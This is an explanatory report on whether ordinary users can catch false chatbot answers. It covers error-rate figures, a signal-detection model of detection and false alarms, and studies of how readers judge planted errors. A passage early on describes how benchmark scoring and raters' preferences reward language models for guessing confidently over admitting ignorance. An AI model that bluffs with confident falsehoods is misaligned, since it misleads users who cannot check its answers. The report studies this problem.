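# Can ordinary users serve as a verification layer for chatbot answers?

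## What it means to rely on users to check answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary prose. They use a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. Most of their answers are right and nearly all of them read well, but some are false. The companies that run these chatbots ask users to check important information. This makes the user a verification layer, the stage between an answer and its use that is supposed to stop wrong answers. Finding out whether ordinary people, especially adolescents, can do this requires measuring how many wrong answers reach them and what they do with those answers.

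### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this stage can be expected to produce false statements even if the collection contains none. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood from a model.) Their argument starts from a simpler task. Give a program a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and have it sort one from the other. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect be able to do this sorting for every sentence it might produce, so generating is at least as hard as sorting. The bound they derive is:

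err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after pretraining. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the bound is close to twice the sorting error rate.

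Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has seen enough text can tell good spelling from bad almost perfectly, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday this way because birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text mentions a fifth of all birthdays exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, while still using correct spelling and grammar. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

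Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance in the second stage, post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. The people whose ratings steer this training also discourage admissions of ignorance, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

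Confident guessing is not a fixed property of the technology. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, though it also cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Models already differ a great deal in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and the older o4-mini 1%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*.

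A model working from its training alone generates a false date by the same steps as a true one, so there is no failed lookup for the program to report. Many users picture the process differently. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students why chatbots hallucinate, and many described a research engine that makes something up when it cannot find the answer in its "database". Web search does add a real lookup, but it also adds new errors, because the page it finds may be out of date or the model may misreport it.

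### How often answers are wrong

OpenAI has measured factual errors on samples of real ChatGPT traffic. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers the GPT-5 models of 2025 and the models they replaced, all with web access.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
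| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The gap between the last two rows matters for ordinary users because gpt-5-main is the successor to GPT-4o, the everyday model, while gpt-5-thinking spends time reasoning before it answers. These rates are also less precise than their decimals suggest, since a different sample of prompts or a stricter grader can evidently change a model's rate by half. For the later GPT-5.2, OpenAI had an AI grader with web access look for errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The website Aigazine reports that 5.8% of responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error, compared with 7.3% from GPT-5 Thinking. In the earlier chart, the rate for GPT-5 Thinking was 4.8%.

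The clearest figures for the models of 2026 are relative ones. According to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, GPT-5.5 Instant produced about 52% fewer hallucinations than its predecessor on critical medical, legal and financial requests. Two newer models replaced it in August 2026. On prompts from the same three fields, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports 62% fewer responses with a factual error from GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free users, and 68% fewer from GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying users get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a reduction of only about 30% for Luna on two other sets of prompts, one heavy in factual questions and one made of conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI chose all these prompts for their difficulty and warns that the error rates on them do not represent everyday use.

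OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users flagged a mistake. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the mistake the user reported. But a conversation enters this set only if somebody noticed something wrong, so better results on it primarily show progress on the kind of error that users already catch.

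The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised an audit of chatbots' answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is based on 2,709 answers to 30 core questions. Journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one (DW, 2025), and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

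That headline figure combines several faults. The most common was sourcing, where 31% of answers had a significant problem, such as a missing citation or one that did not support the claim. This figure may be higher than in ordinary use, because the testers asked each assistant to draw on a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few users do. Significant inaccuracies, the closest match to what a user would call a wrong answer, affected 20% of answers, and the four assistants ranged only from 18% to 22%. The BBC's testers used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, for which OpenAI's own count is 20.6%. The questions and graders differed, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it gives some reason to trust both figures.

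Excluding sourcing problems, the rates varied more by question than by assistant. Journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% on where Elon Musk comes from, but in 47% on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants handled stable, simple facts well but did badly on developing stories, detailed figures and questions that mix fact with opinion. Some failures came from search. When asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.

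Newer models have since replaced the ones in the audit. Even before that, the share of answers with a significant issue on the BBC's own questions fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025. The audit is therefore better evidence of how errors are distributed across questions than of how common they are today. Together, the audit and OpenAI's figures suggest that a current model makes a major factual error in perhaps a few everyday answers per hundred, and in considerably more answers about breaking news or obscure details. This estimate may be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

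### Recognising an error and recognising a machine

Telling AI writing from human writing is a different skill from spotting AI errors, though people sometimes treat it as a defence against those errors. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the reply and need to find out whether it is true. Someone could sort machine text from human text perfectly and still do no better than chance at identifying false answers.

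In the EBU audit, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini denied that any had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A user who remembered the news could catch this error, but skill at recognizing machine-written prose would not help.

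Users can easily confuse recognizing a chatbot's style with spotting its errors. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their students how they identify hallucinations, nearly a fifth of the comments about direct impressions named replies that were trivial, overlong, too general or off the point. One student listed "using big words to make it seem intelligent". Chatbots tend to be wordy in this way even when their answers are true, so a reader who treats wordiness as a sign of error will grow warier of true and false answers alike. For the same reason, experiments in which people guess whether a human or a machine wrote a text are not evidence of how well users catch mistakes.

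### The chain from answer to use

A user has several chances to stop a wrong answer before it does harm. In the audit, Perplexity's answer to a question from Czech Radio was that surrogacy "is prohibited by law" in Czechia, but Czech law neither prohibits nor permits it. Suppose a couple in Prague gets this answer. One of them may know enough to see that it is wrong. If not, they may still look it up, and their search may or may not show what the law is. If they do learn the truth, they still have to change their plans.

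Five quantities describe this chain:

- **e** is the share of all answers that are wrong.
- **r** is the share of wrong answers that the user recognises by reading alone.
- **c** is the share of the remaining wrong answers that the user checks.
- **v** is the share of those checks that reveal the error.
- **a** is the share of recognised errors that the user then avoids acting on.

Reading stops a share r of the wrong answers. Of the 1 − r that survive it, the user checks a share c, and a share v of those checks succeed, which adds (1 − r) × c × v. The sum of the two is the share of wrong answers that the user comes to recognise, and multiplying it by a gives the share that the user actually stops. The rest go through. The residual error, the share of all answers that are wrong and that the user acts on anyway, is then:

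Residual error = e × [1 − a × (r + (1 − r) × c × v)]

Developers control e, the term outside the brackets. The terms inside describe the user, so a safety argument that relies on users is a claim about the value of the bracketed expression. Halving e halves the residual error if users behave as before, but they may not. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, and people have little reason to resist it when a chatbot is nearly always right. A fall in e could therefore lower r and c too.

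The effect of checking depends on the product c × v, so a user who looks up every answer carelessly may stop no more errors than one who looks up a few of them well. Bad citations don't change whether an answer is true, but they can lower v for anyone who tries to follow them. The last factor, a, limits how many errors checking can stop, because a user may recognise an error and still pass it on.

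The values of c and v in the formula refer to errors that users missed when reading the answer, which are likely to be the more plausible ones. A success rate taken from a separate study of checks on glaring mistakes would therefore be too high. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong dose of medicine counts as much as a wrong release date for a film.

### Why caught errors are only half of the score

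A user who rejects every answer reduces the residual error to zero but gets nothing out of the chatbot. Measuring how well users check answers therefore also requires counting the right answers they reject.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, describe over-reliance as trusting or following AI advice in error. When measured, this means accepting a wrong answer, while under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a user recognises or reports as wrong. If a study lets people only read the answers, its detection rate estimates r. If they may also look things up, it estimates r + (1 − r) × c × v, so the two kinds of rate should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

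Users can catch a high share of errors through good judgement or simply by being suspicious. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Counting only the caught errors would have shown the improvement but missed the rejected correct answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar research in the 1950s, separates the two. It needs two rates: H, the share of wrong answers that a person rejects (the detection rate), and F, the share of right answers that the same person rejects (false alarms). The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. Then:

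Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold for doubt: −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity expresses how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, whatever their general readiness to doubt, and a value of zero means not at all. The threshold for doubt, which the theory calls the criterion, expresses how much suspicion the person needs before rejecting an answer. A high value belongs to someone who is slow to doubt. Three invented readers show how far the measures can part company:

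| Reader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 |
| Doubts evenly | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Slow to doubt | 50% | 3% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The first reader has the highest detection rate of the three but no useful sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The third reader has the highest sensitivity, despite missing half of the errors. A lesson or warning label that merely lowers people's threshold for rejecting answers will raise their detection rate without improving their sensitivity.

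False alarms also matter more than they seem to, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong. The second reader, who looks respectable in the table, will reject 4 of the wrong answers and 19 of the right ones. That makes 19 of the reader's 23 doubts mistaken, and a person who keeps finding their doubts mistaken has a fair reason to doubt less.

### Planted errors

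In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so nobody can measure what share of them a user missed. Researchers therefore plant mistakes in answers, show the answers to people and score their responses. Warren and colleagues used a design of this kind with 5,151 participants, varying whether a chatbot's reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine was correct. Because the researchers know beforehand which answers are wrong, such a study can measure both H and F, provided that it includes correct answers too. It can also compare age groups or interfaces on the same mistakes.

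It cannot estimate e, since the researcher chose how many answers would be wrong. That choice also colours the results. A study with one error in every twenty answers would need a great many answers to say anything, so it is tempting to make a large share of them wrong, sometimes half. Signal detection theory has a rule for what a sensible reader should do in each case. Reject an answer when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than this factor:

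[(1 − e) / e] × [cost of rejecting a right answer / cost of accepting a wrong one]

If half of the answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the factor is 1, and any lean towards "wrong" justifies rejecting the answer. If only 5% are wrong, the factor is 19. The reader who doubts evenly catches 80% of the wrong answers in the first setting. In the second, the same reader, with the same sensitivity and a perfectly adjusted threshold, would catch about 18% of the wrong answers and reject fewer than 1% of the right ones. The old threshold would be sensible again only if accepting a wrong answer did 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the answer is about a medicine.

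Real readers do not compute this, and studies differ from daily use in other ways that could raise or lower the share of errors people catch. Participants who know that a study is about accuracy look harder for mistakes than they would at home. But they did not ask the question, may know little about the subject and lose nothing by being wrong. The planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes. The share of errors that people miss in such a study is therefore a poor estimate of the share they miss in daily life, and the share of wrong answers in the study does not show how often chatbots err. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. If fifteen-year-olds miss more of the same planted mistakes than adults do, and reject at least as many of the right answers, that difference is worth taking seriously, even though neither group's score would predict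 how many mistakes it misses in daily life.

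## Can readers tell a wrong answer by reading it?

The share of wrong answers that users recognise by reading alone, r, depends on how many signs of error they can find in the text. A reader who doesn't know the subject can find very few.

### What a reader has to go on

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) planted an error in an answer about what to do on meeting a wolf. The answer correctly recommended making loud noises, but said that this would help you go unnoticed. Readers who know about wolves could catch the error from memory, and others could still notice that the reason contradicts the advice, because noise attracts attention. Anderl and colleagues included such contradictions so that detection would not depend entirely on prior knowledge. A reader who didn't know the death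 toll of the Titanic, the subject of another of their questions, could not spot a wrong figure just by reading it.

Both comparisons can fail without the reader noticing. A claim that doesn't clash with memory may be true, or the reader may remember nothing to compare it with. Contradictions appear only when the text around an error doesn't fit it, and language models may tend to produce text that does. A model generates text piece by piece, each piece following from the ones before. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) therefore conjecture that once a model has given an answer, it generates whatever explanation makes that answer look most likely.

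Readers who find no problem in an answer still have to decide whether to believe it. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) cites a proposal by the psychologists Brashier and Marsh that people judge a claim quickly by how well it fits their memory, how often claims in general are true, and how easy it is to take in. A chatbot's usual accuracy and good prose therefore both make readers more likely to believe each new answer.

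### Why good prose stops being a clue

A language model can give exact figures and explain a matter in a sensible order without having the facts right, so style is a less reliable guide to its accuracy than it can be with human writers. A person who writes that way has usually spent time on the subject, while someone who is bluffing tends to be vague.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared the style of good and bad answers. GPT-3, an early model, answered 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap, and four physicians judged its accuracy. The answers that the physicians considered accurate averaged 44 words and the others 40. Emotional tone and reading difficulty did not differ significantly either. Participants found both kinds equally easy to understand, and easier than the replies that doctors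 had written.

Training can also make answers longer without making them better. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people who compare draft answers during post-training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to produce them. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared chatbot and physician answers to real questions about medication. The physicians did better, although their replies had a median length of 77 words and the chatbot's had a median of 186.

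In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in chatbot answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three models explained their answers at different lengths, and 179 people rated how likely each answer was to be right. The long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Confidence rose with each step in length. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had a 54% chance of rating the right one higher with long explanations and a 57% chance with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

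### Believing first

People who can't judge a claim would be sensible to suspend belief. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested whether people's minds work that way. Descartes thought that we first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it, whereas Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people before they take that step should leave them believing false statements but should not make them doubt true ones.

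Gilbert and colleagues showed 35 students statements defining invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each followed a few seconds later by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they were asked which statements had been true. They correctly identified true statements about as often with the interruption (58%) as without it (55%), but their accuracy on false statements fell from 55% to 35% when they were interrupted. They judged a third of the interrupted false statements to be true.

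This was a small experiment with meaningless words, but later work suggests the same thing. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), people who were under mental load while reading false information about a criminal defendant believed it, and it affected the sentence they chose. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes three preregistered experiments on statements that people had merely come across. For example, reading that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 affected how strongly people believed that it took place during the world wars. Levine's truth-default theory offers a reason for this habit. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* argues that people cooperate more efficiently if they believe one another until something triggers suspicion.

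Abendroth and Richter argue instead that readers automatically check each statement against memory as part of understanding it. Part of their evidence is a task in which people read a claim and then judge only the spelling of its last word. The claim's truth is irrelevant to the task, yet people took about 50 milliseconds longer to answer "yes" after false claims than after true ones. The delay was clear only when the false claim also went against the reader's own beliefs.

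On either account, a chatbot user who knows nothing about the subject and has no reason for suspicion will tend to accept the answer, because even an automatic check needs something in memory to check against.

### The same text in a chat window

Anderl and colleagues tested whether the format of an answer affects how well people judge its accuracy. Across two experiments, 1,222 participants received the same short texts as an encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing or a recording of a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained planted errors. In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia. The difference between the chatbot and the encyclopedia was significant only in the second experiment. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia did not change the results.

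Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer effect of typed chat. They asked 405 people to rate the credibility, from 1 to 5, of two true health texts and two false ones, one of which promoted urine therapy. The true texts averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 whether they appeared as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The false texts averaged 2.2 as an article, 2.6 as a chat and 2.8 as a forum post. Since people rated the false texts most credible as forum posts, a conversational form may make false claims more credible whether or not an AI is involved. However, the forum posts also carried a username that suggested medical expertise, and four texts are a small sample to generalise from.

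One possible explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a message. Simple words, large type and strong contrast all raise it, and people tend to find fluent messages more credible. But Anderl and colleagues' participants found the typed chat no easier to understand than the encyclopedia. They did report a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when reading the chat (3.7 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment). Those who felt this more strongly gave higher credibility ratings, though this is only a correlation. Other evidence on fluency is also mixed. In *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), people often mistook false information for true, but how easily they could process it made little difference.

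Anderl and colleagues' participants rated encyclopedias as more trustworthy than conversational agents overall, but they still found individual texts more credible when a conversational agent delivered them.

### How many wrong answers readers catch

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults fifteen short chatbot conversations about common health problems. The researchers judged the advice accurate in ten and inaccurate in five, without a clinician's review. Most participants rejected the bad advice about heartburn (77%) and about a child with a high fever (71%). Only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, where a mistake can be dangerous, while 31% were neutral and 27% thought it accurate.

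The conversations also varied in tone, and about half carried a disclaimer. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative, and tone had little influence on their trust. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The study can't isolate the effect of tone or disclaimers, because the fifteen conversations did not cover every combination and were not shown in random order.

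Shekar and colleagues found much less doubt. In one experiment, 96 people judged medical replies without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid and 87% of the inaccurate ones, compared with 81% of the doctors' replies. Their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale for accurate AI answers and 3.9 for inaccurate ones. However, "inaccurate" included any answer that most of the four physician raters marked "maybe" or "no", and in a follow-up, physicians rated answers lower when they knew an AI had written them. Some of the participants who accepted the "inaccurate" answers were therefore probably right.

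Steyvers and colleagues used questions with firmer answer keys. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with the model's ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. In pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, participants rated the right one higher 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study also rated right replies only slightly more accurate than wrong ones.

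Early evidence suggested that readers were similarly poor at spotting errors in programming answers. Kabir and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT got more than half of a set of programming questions wrong and that participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. Participants often preferred ChatGPT's answers for their clarity and professional tone. The study used a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date.

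The best result comes from *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). In that study, 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course judged GPT-5.1's solutions to four physics problems, two right and two wrong. They rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements, but also rejected the right ones in 16 of 76.

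The formulas for sensitivity and threshold put these results on one scale. Steyvers and colleagues collected probabilities instead of verdicts, so sensitivity in their study is √2 × z(A), where A is the chance of rating a right answer higher than a wrong one.

| Study | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca (physics students) | 92% | 21% | 2.2 | −0.3 |
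| Denecke and Gabarron (common health problems) | 58% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Shekar and colleagues (medical questions, loose labels) | 13% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Steyvers and colleagues (exam and trivia questions) | – | – | 0.3–0.4 | – |

These values are rough because they pool very different people and questions and count neutral ratings as acceptance, but the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. A reader's sensitivity seems to depend heavily on the subject, and the low detection rate in Shekar and colleagues' experiment reflects a high threshold as well as low sensitivity.

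The students had an unusually low threshold for calling a solution wrong, perhaps because the survey had just asked them how well they could detect AI hallucinations. Their suspicion was reasonable because half of the solutions were wrong. If only 5 in 100 answers were wrong, and missing a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a correct one, students who adjusted their threshold perfectly would catch about 41% of the wrong answers instead of 92%. Readers with the sensitivity of Denecke and Gabarron's participants would catch about 5% under the same conditions. Medical answers justify more suspicion than this calculation assumes, because missing an error can do more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

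### What prior knowledge buys

The students' success suggests that knowing the subject helps a great deal, though they also differed from the other participants in other ways. Steyvers and colleagues tested people without such knowledge, who rated a model's answers to exam questions and then chose their own. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

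Readers can miss an error even when they know the relevant fact. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, trace this "Moses illusion" to experiments by Erickson and Mattson. Participants in those experiments knew the facts and had been told that some questions might be faulty, yet they answered 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. Replacing Noah with Nixon removed the effect. A leading explanation is that people check only parts of a sentence against memory and accept the whole sentence if enough of it fits.

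In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question had a "can't say" option, which made errors easy to report. Students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, a sensitivity of about 1. Ignorance explains some of the misses, since a similar group of students had known only about 70% of the underlying facts. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, and the illusion shrank only slightly, so lack of motivation is unlikely to be the main cause.

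Drawing attention to the wrong word helps more. Erickson and Mattson roughly halved the rate of the illusion, to about 27%, by putting Moses at the start of a statement and asking whether it was true. But a chatbot user doesn't know which word to check. A reader can miss a wrong name or date in an otherwise correct paragraph if it closely resembles the right one, even if they would have answered a direct question about it correctly.

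Abendroth and Richter measured the value of knowledge one fact at a time. In their fourth experiment, 226 people judged 40 claims about disputed subjects such as vegan diets for children. Beforehand, each participant had answered a multiple-choice question on the fact needed to judge each claim. Knowing that fact lowered the odds of a wrong judgement by only about a quarter. Whether the claim agreed with the participant's own position on the dispute made a larger difference:

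| Claim | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the reader's beliefs | 53% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Contradicts the reader's beliefs | 69% | 38% | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Participants told true claims from false ones about equally well whether or not they liked the claim, but they needed more reason to doubt a claim they liked before rejecting it. The claims did not come from a chatbot, but the same should hold for chatbot answers, so more users will accept a wrong answer when it matches what they already think, even if they are no worse at judging it.

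### Do confident readers judge better?

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on questions like the ones they had just seen. For each subject, the researchers then compared people who expected to get more than half right with everyone else. With GPT-3.5's answers, the confident group rated a right answer above a wrong one 60% of the time and the others did so 58% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-rated expertise also made no difference with the other model tested this way.

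Deutsch and Oca report that students who used AI more often scored lower on the four problems (a correlation of −0.36), as did students who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations (−0.30, just short of statistical significance). They interpret this as poorer detection of hallucinations. But the score counts all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes in the study were rejections of right solutions. The frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, and 38 students and four problems are too few to be sure.

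In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study, frequent chatbot users found the false texts in chat format about as credible as other people did. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between people's trust in the advice and their age, their previous use of chatbots for medical advice or their confidence in understanding health information. But they analysed average trust across good and bad advice, so such confidence could still help people spot errors. Someone who trusts the good advice more and the bad advice less could have the same average as anyone else.

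The engineering students' confidence in a particular verdict was no better a guide to whether it was right. They were highly confident in most of their judgements, right or wrong, including several of the six in which they accepted a wrong solution. People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to look it up, so readers are least likely to check the wrong answers they accept with confidence.

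## How often do users decide to check?

A user who misses an error when reading an answer can still catch it by looking the answer up. The quantity c is the share of missed errors for which the user does this, whether or not the check succeeds. It depends on how people treat answers in which they noticed nothing wrong.

### When a check is worth the trouble

Checking takes time and usually confirms what the chatbot wrote, so a sensible user won't check everything. A check pays when:

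believed error rate × chance that the check works × loss avoided > cost of the check

The believed error rate is the user's estimate of the chance that this answer is wrong. The chance that the check works is the user's estimate of v, the share of checks on wrong answers that reveal the error. The loss avoided is the harm the user would suffer by acting on a wrong answer.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and reveals half of all errors, and acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. Checking a wrong answer then prevents an average loss of 10 minutes, so checking saves time overall only if the answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer would waste an eight-hour day, that threshold would fall to about 0.8%. If the check took 10 minutes and a wrong answer wasted 20, checking would never save time.

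The losses people report are mostly small. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, covers British students and workers who use AI. Among those who had found problems in AI output, 55% of students and 58% of workers said the problems caused a minor inconvenience at most, while 9% of students and 7% of workers reported a serious problem.

The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a worker puts a false figure in a report, a colleague who relies on it may lose a day's work while the worker loses nothing. Users who count only their own losses will therefore check less than would be best for everyone. Some users do think of others. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they double-check the accuracy of AI information before sharing it.

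### What happens when errors become rare

If 25% of answers are wrong, the user with the 2-minute check and the 20-minute loss saves time overall by checking every answer. This assumes, for simplicity, that the user notices no errors just by reading and never acts on an error after finding it. The checks catch half of the errors, and the user acts on the other half, which make up 12.5% of all answers.

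Now suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 5%. Each check still takes 2 minutes but saves only half a minute on average, so a sensible user stops checking. Wrong answers that the user relies on fall from 12.5% to 5% of all answers, but the user no longer catches any errors.

| Answers that are wrong | Does checking pay? | Errors the user catches | Wrong answers used (share of all answers) | Average minutes lost per answer, including checks |
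|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | Half | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| 21% | Yes | Half | 10.5% | 4.1 |
| 19% | No | None | 19% | 3.8 |
| 5% | No | None | 5% | 1.0 |

The user is right to stop checking, because they lose less time than before. But all remaining protection against errors now comes from the model. In the formula for residual error, the bracketed term for the user has risen from one half to its maximum of one.

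The middle rows show that a small improvement in a model can increase the number of errors that get through. When the error rate falls from 21% to 19%, this user stops checking, and the share of wrong answers used rises from 10.5% to 19%. The user still saves time overall, but anyone who suffers from the errors and doesn't do the checking, such as the colleague with the report, is worse off. Real people don't switch at an exact threshold, so a real increase would be less abrupt, if it happened at all.

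Users don't know the true error rate, but to decide how often to check, they only need to know how often their checks turn up an error. People who check regularly can learn this from experience, but people who have stopped checking learn much less. If they move from asking about simple facts to asking about breaking news, where the EBU's audit found far more faults, they might go on accepting answers as before. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents said they had rarely or never received a false answer in the previous 30 days, but they could count only the false answers they had noticed.

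A survey by the security company F-Secure, *AI chatbots* (2026), is consistent with this. It covers more than 1,000 chatbot users in the United States and Britain. Of those who used chatbots for many kinds of tasks, 41% rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 26% of those who used them only for certain kinds of tasks or for simple ones. F-Secure suggests that broad users come to trust the tool in general and stop judging each subject separately. It also points out that the cause may run the other way, because people who seldom check may feel more comfortable using a chatbot for everything.

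People who still check are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, as the signal detection rule predicts. Psychologists call a similar pattern in visual search the low-prevalence effect. People who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of them when few bags contain one.

### Automation bias

People may also check less without making any such calculation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They explained both automation bias and complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely than they should, in terms of attention. According to their review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not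 remove them.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, draws on this review to explain why people rely too much on machines. People tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, especially under time pressure, and they often believe a machine's analysis is better than their own. A student who asks a chatbot for the date of an event while writing an essay fits this description well.

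Chatbot answers are easier to check, though, than the output of many of the systems in this research. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, points out that people who use decision aids often have to act on a recommendation before they can check it, whereas chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with other sources. The older research therefore helps explain why people skip checks, but it can't show how often chatbot users do.

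### How often people say they check

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. All of them used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they check the chatbot's answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always.

The 94.7% figure combines people who check one answer in a hundred with people who check nearly all of them. The standard for "some of the time" was also probably low, because the survey covered seven ways of checking, including talking to a friend. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' agreement averaged 3.4 for the statement that they often double-check and 3.1 for the statement that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

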